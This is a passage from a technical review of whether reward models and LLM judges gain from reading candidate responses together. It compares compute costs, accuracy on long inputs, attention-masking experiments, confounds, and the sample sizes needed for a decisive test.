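which simplifies to p > √2 · r. The prompt therefore has to be about 1.4 times as long as one response. If a video takes up 20,000 tokens and each response 200, two separate runs need 816 million token pairs and one joint run needs 416 million. Joint runs in both orders need 832 million. By this count, an order swap always costs more than separate scoring, however long the prompt is.

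Yang and colleagues measured the speedup from joint scoring on an H100 graphics processor. With two responses, their joint model was about 1.9 times as fast as separate scoring, so running it again with the order swapped would have cancelled the speedup. With four responses to an image, it was about twice as fast, well below the nearly fourfold speedup they found for video, because the responses make up more of the input when the prompt is an image. As the number of responses to the same video rose from two to 16, the joint model's time hardly changed, while the time for separate scoring grew in proportion.

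But this saving comes from processing the prompt once instead of once per response, and a scalar model can do that too. In a left-to-right model, the prompt's vectors don't depend on the response that follows, so the developer can store them and reuse them. Counted on the same scale as before, the costs are then

separate runs: p² + 4pr + 2r²

one joint run: p² + 4pr + 4r²

The joint run now always computes attention for 2r² more token pairs, which are the pairs between the two responses. In the video example, the totals are practically the same, at 416.16 million pairs for the joint run against 416.08 million.

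Attention is also usually the smaller part of a large model's computation at these lengths. The rest grows in proportion to the number of tokens. In the first example, scoring the responses separately processes 5,000 tokens, one joint run processes 4,500, and joint runs in both orders process 9,000. A single joint run may therefore need no more computation than two separate runs, and most of the extra computation comes from repeating the joint run in the other order.

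### Accuracy on long responses

Most current models can fit two long responses in their context windows. All 14 models that Fu and colleagues tested in 2025 had advertised windows of more than 32,000 tokens. But a judge can receive a whole response and still miss the one detail that matters to the comparison.

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with near-identical pairs. Gemini 2.5 wrote responses of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers inserted a false statement or harmful content into one copy, and a similar but correct or harmless passage at the same place in the other, to keep the two versions similar in length and fluency. They made 7,200 pairs and compared two judges, GPT-4o and the scalar reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B.

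GPT-4o was fairly accurate on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but generally got worse as they grew longer. It also missed more errors in the middle of a response than at either end. The scalar model's accuracy depended much less on length, but it did better when the error was near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that it learned this pattern from training pairs, in which the text differs only after the shared prompt. It may also do better there because it takes its score from the last token.

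GPT-4o probably read both responses in one input, as the generative judges did in the benchmark's main results. If so, its input for the longest pairs was about 16,000 tokens, while the scalar model's inputs were about 8,000 each. That could explain part of GPT-4o's decline, but the judges also differ in training and in how they produce a verdict. Having GPT-4o score each response separately would show how much of the decline comes from the joint input. GPT-4o is old, so its scores are weak evidence of how accurate judges are now.

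A judge can still be accurate when it reads two long responses together. The benchmark also contains 458 maths pairs whose solutions average about 6,000 tokens each. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the correct solution in 90.2% of them when it read both together, while the best scalar model tested reached 78.7%. When Gemini rated the solutions separately, it reached 64.9%, but that figure counts every tie as an error. These pairs are also easier to compare than their length suggests, because the two solutions reach different results, and a judge that can solve the problem may need to check only those.

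Training on longer text may help joint judges. Huang and colleagues made 30,000 preference pairs, divided them into four groups by length, and trained generative and scalar models on each group. The generative models tended to be more accurate on the benchmark after training on longer responses, while the scalar models performed about the same whichever group they trained on.

### When the source document is long

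Sometimes the responses are short but the judge has to check them against a long document. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested judges on such pairs with up to 128,000 tokens of context. The table shows accuracy at four context lengths for some of the judges; guessing would score 50%. The last row is Con-J after Tang and colleagues trained it on long inputs.

| Judge | 4K | 16K | 32K | 128K |
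| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 57.5% | 56.5% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.4% | 59.6% | 64.2% | 80.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 74.9% | 44.5% | 32.8% | 36.5% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4% | 27.4% | 16.8% | 0.8% |
| Con-J with LongRM training | 65.4% | 54.8% | 48.2% | 73.9% |

Scores far below 50% reflect both poor judgement and failure to produce a usable answer, since guessing between two answers would score about 50%. Tang and colleagues found that judges given long inputs often failed to give a verdict in the required format, and sometimes gave an explanation that contradicted their verdict. In the last column, the inputs also far exceeded Con-J's native limit of 32,000 tokens.

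Gemini and Qwen2.5 were most accurate on the longest inputs, which suggests that those pairs were easier in other ways. The labels come from automatic metrics, such as word overlap with a reference summary, so they may not reflect small factual differences well. The table is better evidence that some judges fail on long inputs than of how much length lowers accuracy.

Extending a model's context window doesn't solve the problem by itself. Tang and colleagues extended Con-J's window to 128,000 tokens in two standard ways, one of which needs no training. Both methods somewhat improved its accuracy on long contexts but substantially lowered it on the short contexts in RewardBench.

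Their own method first picks out the parts of a document that matter for the verdict. A strong model judges the responses using only those parts, and the researchers then restore the rest of the document to make a long training example. After a second stage of training, which rewards explanations that match the verdict, Con-J had almost the same RewardBench score as before. Two scalar models gained only about 2 points from similar data, partly because they were already accurate.

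### Distance between matching passages

When two near-identical responses are placed one after the other, each passage is about one response length away from its match. If two 2,000-token answers differ only in a date, with "1869" in the first and "1896" in the second, the two dates are about 2,000 tokens apart. Longer responses therefore increase both the input length and the distance between matching passages.

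Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, separated these two effects. They kept the input at about 32,000 tokens and varied the spacing of ten relevant items, such as table entries that a model had to retrieve. The spacing ranged from adjacent to evenly spread, with items roughly 3,600 tokens apart. On the two retrieval tasks, performance fell sharply when small gaps were introduced and then more slowly as the gaps widened.

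Larger models weren't much better at handling gaps between items. Going from 7 billion to 14 billion parameters greatly reduced one model family's difficulty with items in the middle of the input, but even its 72-billion-parameter version did worse when the items were far apart. These are 2024 models, and collecting ten items is a different task from comparing two passages, but the results give a reason to think that distance hurts performance separately from position.

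The omission tests by Fu and colleagues are closer to a joint comparison, because the model reads both an original text and an edited copy. For poems, accuracy fell as the texts grew longer, even when the whole input was under 5,000 tokens. Length explained about 55% of the variation in scores on poems, but only 19% on number sequences and 8% on code.

Models also scored lower when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single difference between two responses may be hard to detect. Part of this drop may come from the F1 measure, since the same number of false alarms lowers the score more when there are few real omissions to find.

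Moving the instructions from before the two texts to after them lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on poems from 78.8% to 66.1%, and two other models also got worse. Tian and colleagues also found that performance fell when they put the query after the data. These results are consistent with one-way attention, in which each token can draw only on earlier tokens, and they suggest that a joint judge should receive its criteria before the responses.

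### Aligning the segments

A developer can bring matching passages closer together by interleaving the responses. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Split and Merge*, did this with a method called PORTIA, which works in four steps:

1. It finds the sentence boundaries in both responses, or suitable breaks in the case of code.
2. It cuts each response into three parts of similar length and arranges them as a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, a₃, b₃.
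3. The judge compares the responses in both orders. If the verdicts agree, PORTIA accepts the result.
4. If they disagree, PORTIA looks for the cuts that give matching parts the most words in common, and the judge tries again in both orders.

With 2,000-token responses, this reduces the distance between matching passages from 2,000 tokens to about 670. It also lets a left-to-right model use earlier parts of the second response when it processes later parts of the first.

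When judges had to name the better answer, PORTIA raised the share of consistent verdicts from 93.4% to 97.0% for GPT-4 and from 28.3% to 83.3% for Claude 2. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and PORTIA has the judge try again whenever the first two verdicts disagree. If verdicts agreed half the time by chance, two attempts would raise consistency to 75%.

Agreement with people is a better test, and it improved less. Of 80 questions, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of five human judges on 48 before interleaving and 52 after, while GPT-3.5 went from 44 to 51. Neither result shows whether interleaving helps a judge detect a small factual error.

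Interleaving also breaks up each response. Suppose the first part of a Suez answer contains the details about digging that contradict 1896, and the opening year comes in the third part. Two parts of the other answer now stand between these statements in addition to the answer's own second part, so the contradiction may be harder to notice. Code is especially vulnerable because its parts depend on one another. It accounted for 17% of PORTIA's failures, the largest share of any of the eight categories. (Li and colleagues call these shares "failure rates", but they add up to 100%.)

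PORTIA doesn't shorten the input either. Li and colleagues note that two very long responses could still exceed the judge's context window, and the labels for the parts add a few more tokens.

### Showing only the differences

When two responses are nearly identical, an ordinary file-comparison program can find the differences before the judge reads them. The judge would then need only the prompt and the two versions of the sentence with the date. This avoids truncation and removes the long stretch of text between the two versions, and the judge still decides which one is right.

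However, a short excerpt can leave out context the judge needs. If it omits the sentence about digging, the judge can't use that sentence to reject 1896. The excerpt can also hide what a pronoun refers to, whether a later sentence corrects the error, or whether a changed variable name breaks a program further down.

A compromise is to give the judge one complete response and a list of the places where the other differs. In the earlier example, a 100-token list would make the input 2,600 tokens long and require 6.76 million token pairs, about half as many as two separate runs. The judge might treat the complete response as the original and the other as an edited copy, so it would still make sense to run the comparison both ways. If the responses were written independently, the list would include almost every sentence, and the input would be about as long as one with both complete responses.

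## What else could explain a gain from joint reading

If a joint model judges the Suez pair and others like it correctly more often than a scalar model does, attention between the responses is one possible reason. But the two models usually also differ in their training data, how they produce a verdict and how much computation they use, and any of these differences could raise accuracy by itself.

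### Losses, output layers and written reasoning

A joint classifier may beat a judge trained on absolute ratings only because of its loss, since a scorer that reads one response at a time can also learn from comparisons. *Think Before You Score* trains such a scorer for generated images. The model rates the preferred and rejected images in separate runs, and during reinforcement learning a rating of the preferred image earns a reward only if it exceeds the rejected image's average rating by a set margin. To rule out the loss as the explanation, researchers should train the joint and single-response models with the same loss on the same pairs.

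The output layer is harder to match. Dong and colleagues' joint model kept its pretrained output layer, while their scalar model had to learn a new one from scratch. Before any preference training, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct got 73.5% of RewardBench's Reasoning pairs right when prompted, and the joint model could build on that ability directly. A fairer baseline would take one response and output "good" or "bad" through the pretrained layer, much as monoT5 outputs "true" or "false".

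Written reasoning can also produce a large gain without joint reading. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on the same preference data. Both score one response at a time. One is a scalar model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the other writes criteria and an assessment before it gives a score.

| Test | Scalar model | Model that writes first |
| --- | --- | --- |
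| RewardBench | 86.3% | 84.3% |
| RM-Bench | 70.3% | 78.7% |
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 56.2% | 74.7% |

The 8.4-point gain on RM-Bench is as large as most gains that researchers have credited to joint reading. Some of it may come from reinforcement learning or the criteria, which only the second model had. A controlled comparison would either let both judges write, with similar length limits, or let neither write.

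### Extra runs and easy test pairs

Joint judges often get more computation, as V1 did with its extra ratings. Running the judge again with the responses swapped also adds computation, and averaging the two runs can cancel errors unrelated to comparing the responses.

*Seeing the Options* (Li, 2026) measured how much averaging alone can add. The task is to choose which part of a screen to click or tap, given a request and up to 16 image crops. Averaging a joint model's answers over five orders of the crops raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 points on four sets of phone screens. On three sets of web pages, the changes were +1.2, -0.2 and +0.5 points. Researchers can remove this advantage by scoring the joint model on one random order per pair. Otherwise, the separate method should get equal computation. For a scalar model, that means training a second copy, because running the same copy twice returns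 the same score.

A larger base model or more training data can also raise accuracy, so both formats need the same base model and the same amount of training data. Coarse ratings can make separate scoring look worse than it is, but fractional scores and half credit for ties prevent this.

The test pairs may also contain clues to who wrote each response, as RewardBench's maths pairs do. Using pairs in which one model wrote both responses removes those clues, and using near-identical pairs also removes most other differences in style.

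### Blocking attention and nothing else

A decisive experiment would train two copies of a joint model with the same starting weights, response pairs, loss and number of steps. Both copies would receive the prompt and both responses, but in one copy the tokens of each response could not use information from the other response.

An attention mask does this. It is a table of numbers that the model adds to its attention scores before converting them into shares. Adding zero leaves a score unchanged, and adding minus infinity makes the share zero. *CuBridge* (2026), a system for building fast attention code, gives the mask for several responses to one prompt, which in slightly simplified form is:

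M_ij = 0 if j ≤ i and token j is in the prompt or in the same response as token i

M_ij = -∞ otherwise

With this mask, when the model processes "1896" in the second Suez answer, it can use the prompt and the earlier words in that answer, but not "1869" in the first. Developers already use the mask in reward-model training to avoid processing a shared prompt twice, so the experiment needs little new software.

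The experiment's designer also has to decide how to number token positions. If the prompt has 100 tokens and each response has 200, the responses normally occupy positions 101-300 and 301-500, so the numbers still show which response came second. Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Rubric Spans are Label Representations*, where a model grades students' short answers. Their input contains the answer followed by a description of each possible mark, and they restart the numbering for each description. Restarting it for each response would put both at 101-300. But changing the numbering in only one copy would add a second difference between the copies, so the main comparison should number the tokens the same way in both.

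The place where the model produces its verdict matters as well. A token that comes after both responses can draw on both, so it can compare them even if they cannot attend to each other. Sun and colleagues drop such a token for this reason and take each score from the last token of its own description. For a model that does use a final token, three versions would separate the two kinds of comparison:

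| Version | Responses can attend to each other | Verdict can draw on both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully joint | Yes | Yes |
| Responses isolated | No | Yes |
| Fully separate | No | No |

The gap between the first two rows measures the effect of attention between the responses, and the gap between the last two measures the effect of comparing the responses at the verdict. The judge shouldn't write any reasoning in this experiment, because every written token could draw on both responses.

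The experiment would be simple with Yang and colleagues' design, which already takes a score from the last token of each response. In their left-to-right model, the mask would change only the second response's score. Their comparison of joint and single-response models is already close to this experiment, because both are trained with the same loss when there are two responses. But 35.1% of the examples in their full dataset have more than two responses, and for those the losses differ.

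In some current models, masking attention between candidates doesn't fully separate them. In Qwen3.5, 24 of the 32 layers use linear attention, which carries a running summary from each token to the next, so information still passes between candidates. Li solved this by processing each candidate from a saved copy of the model's state at the end of the shared text. To check for leaks, Li changed one candidate and confirmed that the final vectors of all the others stayed the same.

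### A joint model retrained with its candidates isolated

Li's study is the closest to the decisive experiment so far. The joint model, OneJev-4B, reads the request and all the crops in one sequence and answers with a letter. Li trained it on 7,751 steps from tasks on real websites, then trained a second version from the same released weights with the crops isolated from one another in every layer. Both versions used the same data, training settings and random seed. In the second version, the token that gives the answer could still draw on every crop, so the comparison corresponds to the first two rows of the table above.

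| Version | New websites | New subject areas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint, matched run | 92.1% | 94.2% |
| Joint, average of five runs | 91.7% | 94.1% |
| Retrained with crops isolated | 91.0% | 93.9% |

Blocking attention between the crops lowered the score by 1.1 points on new websites and 0.4 on new subject areas. Neither loss is clearly different from zero, since the 95% intervals run from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 0.1, and from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 0.3. Compared with the average of five joint runs, the losses are 0.7 and 0.3 points. In a related model, letting each crop draw on the request raised the score by 11 to 13 points. This agrees with the document-ranking results, where reading the query with the passage helped far more than reading two passages together.

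Li also tried the reverse, adding connections between crops to a model that had encoded each crop only with the request. None of the connections helped more than an extra round of ordinary training. They didn't help on the hardest quarter of steps either, where the model's vectors for the right crop and its strongest rival were almost the same. The model was right on about 70% of those steps and over 99% of the rest.

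These results count against a large benefit from attention between candidates, but only for this task. The right button is usually clear from the request alone, and the model already ranked 97.4% of the training steps correctly before Li added connections inside the encoder, which left few errors from which it could learn to use them. Li also trained the isolated version only once.

Search passages allow a similar comparison, because Schlatt and colleagues describe monoELECTRA as essentially Set-Encoder without attention between passages. On ordinary relevance, the small versions of the two models differed by an average of 0.008 in nDCG@10, slightly more than the large versions did. Attention between passages did seem to help on the novelty task. There, the researchers gave the same training to a version of Set-Encoder that used a different token to carry information between passages. It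 scored 0.773 on the 2019 queries, compared with 0.821 for the original, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

Sun and colleagues found that blocking attention between the descriptions of the marks and restarting their position numbers consistently improved grading on a Portuguese test that the model had not trained on. They argue that attention between descriptions can help on a familiar benchmark but makes the model depend on the wording and order of that benchmark's marking scheme. Their isolated version also lacks a summary of the whole input, so attention isn't the only difference.

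### Why blocking only at test time is weaker evidence

Blocking attention in a finished model takes much less compute than training a second one. But the model learned its weights with that attention available, so blocking it gives the model a kind of input it has never processed. A drop in accuracy then reflects both the missing information and the unfamiliar input.

Li isolated the crops in the trained joint model without retraining it, and accuracy on new websites fell by 30.9 points, from 92.1% to 61.2%. Accuracy fell sharply even when the correct crop came first, where isolation left that crop's vectors unchanged. After retraining, the loss was 1.1 points.

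This casts doubt on the drops of 8 to 9 points that Wang and colleagues found when they blocked attention between two responses at test time. Their results for each order on RewardBench's reasoning problems add to the doubt:

| Judge | Better response first, normal | Better response first, blocked | Better response second, normal | Better response second, blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
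| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 43.7% | 66.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 62.1% | 60.7% | 54.3% | 44.1% |

Llama lost accuracy only when the better response came first, and Qwen lost accuracy mostly when it came second. The accuracy gap between the two orders grew from 14 to 23 points for Llama and from 8 to 17 points for Qwen. Llama also switched from favouring the first response to favouring the second. A stronger position bias pulls average accuracy towards 50% even if the judge has lost no information about which response is better. Also giving both responses the same position numbers hardly helped, with average accuracies of 56.5% and 53.4%.

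In *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked attention between four candidate answers at test time. The judge, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had to name the best candidate and give its own final answer. With attention blocked, it named the same candidate as it had without the block in only 22% to 32% of cases, while a random choice would match 25% of the time. They conclude that the judge depends on interaction between candidates.

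The judge does seem to depend on that interaction, but the result doesn't show that the interaction improves its choices. The accuracy of the judge's own answers changed by less than 1.5 points in three of four settings and fell by 6.5 points in the fourth. The percentages imply 153 questions per setting, so the largest drop is only ten questions. Agreement with the original judge also doesn't show that a choice is correct, because the original choice may have been wrong.

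### Changing the partner, the compute and the number of differences

Replacing the other response offers another check that doesn't require a mask. To compare the Suez answers a and b, a researcher could pair each with the same unrelated text u, such as an answer about the Panama Canal, and calculate

s(a, u) - s(b, u)

where s is the joint model's raw output. If the sign of this difference picks the better answer as often as a direct comparison does, reading a and b together adds nothing. The raw output is necessary because both answers should easily beat u, so both probabilities would be close to 100%. The model should also see unrelated partners in training, or the test would have the same problem as a test-time block.

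A second partner response could be an answer about the Suez Canal that omits the opening year. If accuracy improves only when the partner gives a different year, the model is probably using the mismatch between the years. The FOCUS test with a differently worded reference partly checked this.

To test whether extra computation explains the gain, researchers can compare the joint model with an ensemble of scalar models. Two scalar models need about as much computation as one order swap, at 10,000 tokens against 9,000 in the earlier example with 2,000-token responses. Suppose one scalar model ranks 72% of pairs correctly, with normally distributed errors. Its average lead for the better response is then 0.58 times the spread of its errors. Averaging two equally good models keeps the lead the same and multiplies the spread by

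√((1 + c) / 2)

where c is the correlation between their errors. If c is 0.5, accuracy rises to 75%, and if c is 0.9, it rises only to about 72.5%. An ensemble could therefore match a three-point gain from joint reading if the two models make sufficiently different mistakes.

The third check is to plot the gain from joint reading against the number of tokens that differ. If the gain comes from locating small differences, it should be largest for near-identical pairs and shrink as the texts diverge. If it comes from style cues, it should grow, because there is more style to compare. Planting the same wrong year in many copies of an answer, then rewording none, a quarter, half or all of the other sentences, would vary the number of differences while keeping the error the same. Sorting existing pairs by similarity would be misleading, because the faults in near-identical pairs may be easier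 or harder to judge.

### Which results survive these controls

In the table, "same output" means the same loss and form of answer, and "extra compute ruled out" means the joint method had no advantage in computation. "Partly" means the study, or a recalculation from its figures, removes some of the problem.

| Study | Same model and data | Same output | Extra compute ruled out | Ties ruled out | Style controlled | Attention blocked |
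| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dong and colleagues | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| GRAM | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| FBI | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| FOCUS | Yes | No | Unclear | No | Yes | No |
| V1 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| SCORPIO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
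| Tripathi and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Schlatt and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | In training |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | At test time |
| Liang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | At test time |
| Li | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | In training |

No study used every control, and none seems to have retrained a preference model on text responses with the block in place. The output layer could explain the gains in GRAM and *RLHF Workflow*, and the gain in *RLHF Workflow* came entirely from maths pairs with clues to authorship. The loss can't easily explain the gain on two-response tests for Yang and colleagues' Molmo2 model, but the gain reversed on image pairs when the base model was Qwen3-VL.

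FBI's result for factual errors holds up better. Joint reading still has a 6-point gain after ties and split verdicts get half credit. This gain doesn't include any benefit from averaging two orders, because joint accuracy scored this way equals the average accuracy of the two single orders. A finer scale for the separate scores might still remove some of the gain.

SCORPIO's lead on HMMT and the puzzles, with equal compute, is good evidence that reading several solutions together can help. But the judge writes out its reasoning, so it may compare the solutions there, without needing attention between the solutions themselves. Tripathi and colleagues' finding that an assertive style keeps joint judges from noticing broken rules also remains evidence that joint reading can do harm.

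### How many pairs the experiment needs

Suppose the copy with full attention is right on 75% of pairs and the blocked copy on 72%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, which puts 1.96 and 0.84 into the formula. If each copy judges its own independent set of pairs, each set needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.72 × 0.28) / 0.03² ≈ 3,390 pairs

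or about 6,800 in total.

Having both copies judge the same pairs takes fewer, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If d is the share of pairs on which exactly one copy is right, then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d - 0.03²) / 0.03²

| Share of pairs on which exactly one copy is right | Pairs needed |
| --- | --- |
| 39% (unrelated errors) | 3,390 |
| 20% | 1,730 |
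| 10% | 860 |

Two copies of one model probably make many of the same mistakes, so one or two thousand near-identical pairs might be enough. Detecting a smaller effect would require many more pairs. Li's interval for new websites implies that exactly one of the two versions was right on about 4% of the 973 steps. At that rate, reliably detecting a 1.1-point difference would take about 2,400 steps.

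These figures assume independent pairs. RewardBench's 984 code pairs would be just enough to detect a three-point gain between the two LLaMA models, but they come from only 164 problems. In Li's data, steps from the same task share a website and an instruction, and allowing for this made some intervals up to 27% wider. Making up for a 27% increase would take about 1.6 times as many steps.

Adding test pairs also wouldn't remove the variation between training runs. The accuracy of Li's five joint runs had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so the difference between two single runs would vary by about 0.4 points from chance alone. That matters little for a three-point gain, but measuring a half-point gain would require training each version several times.
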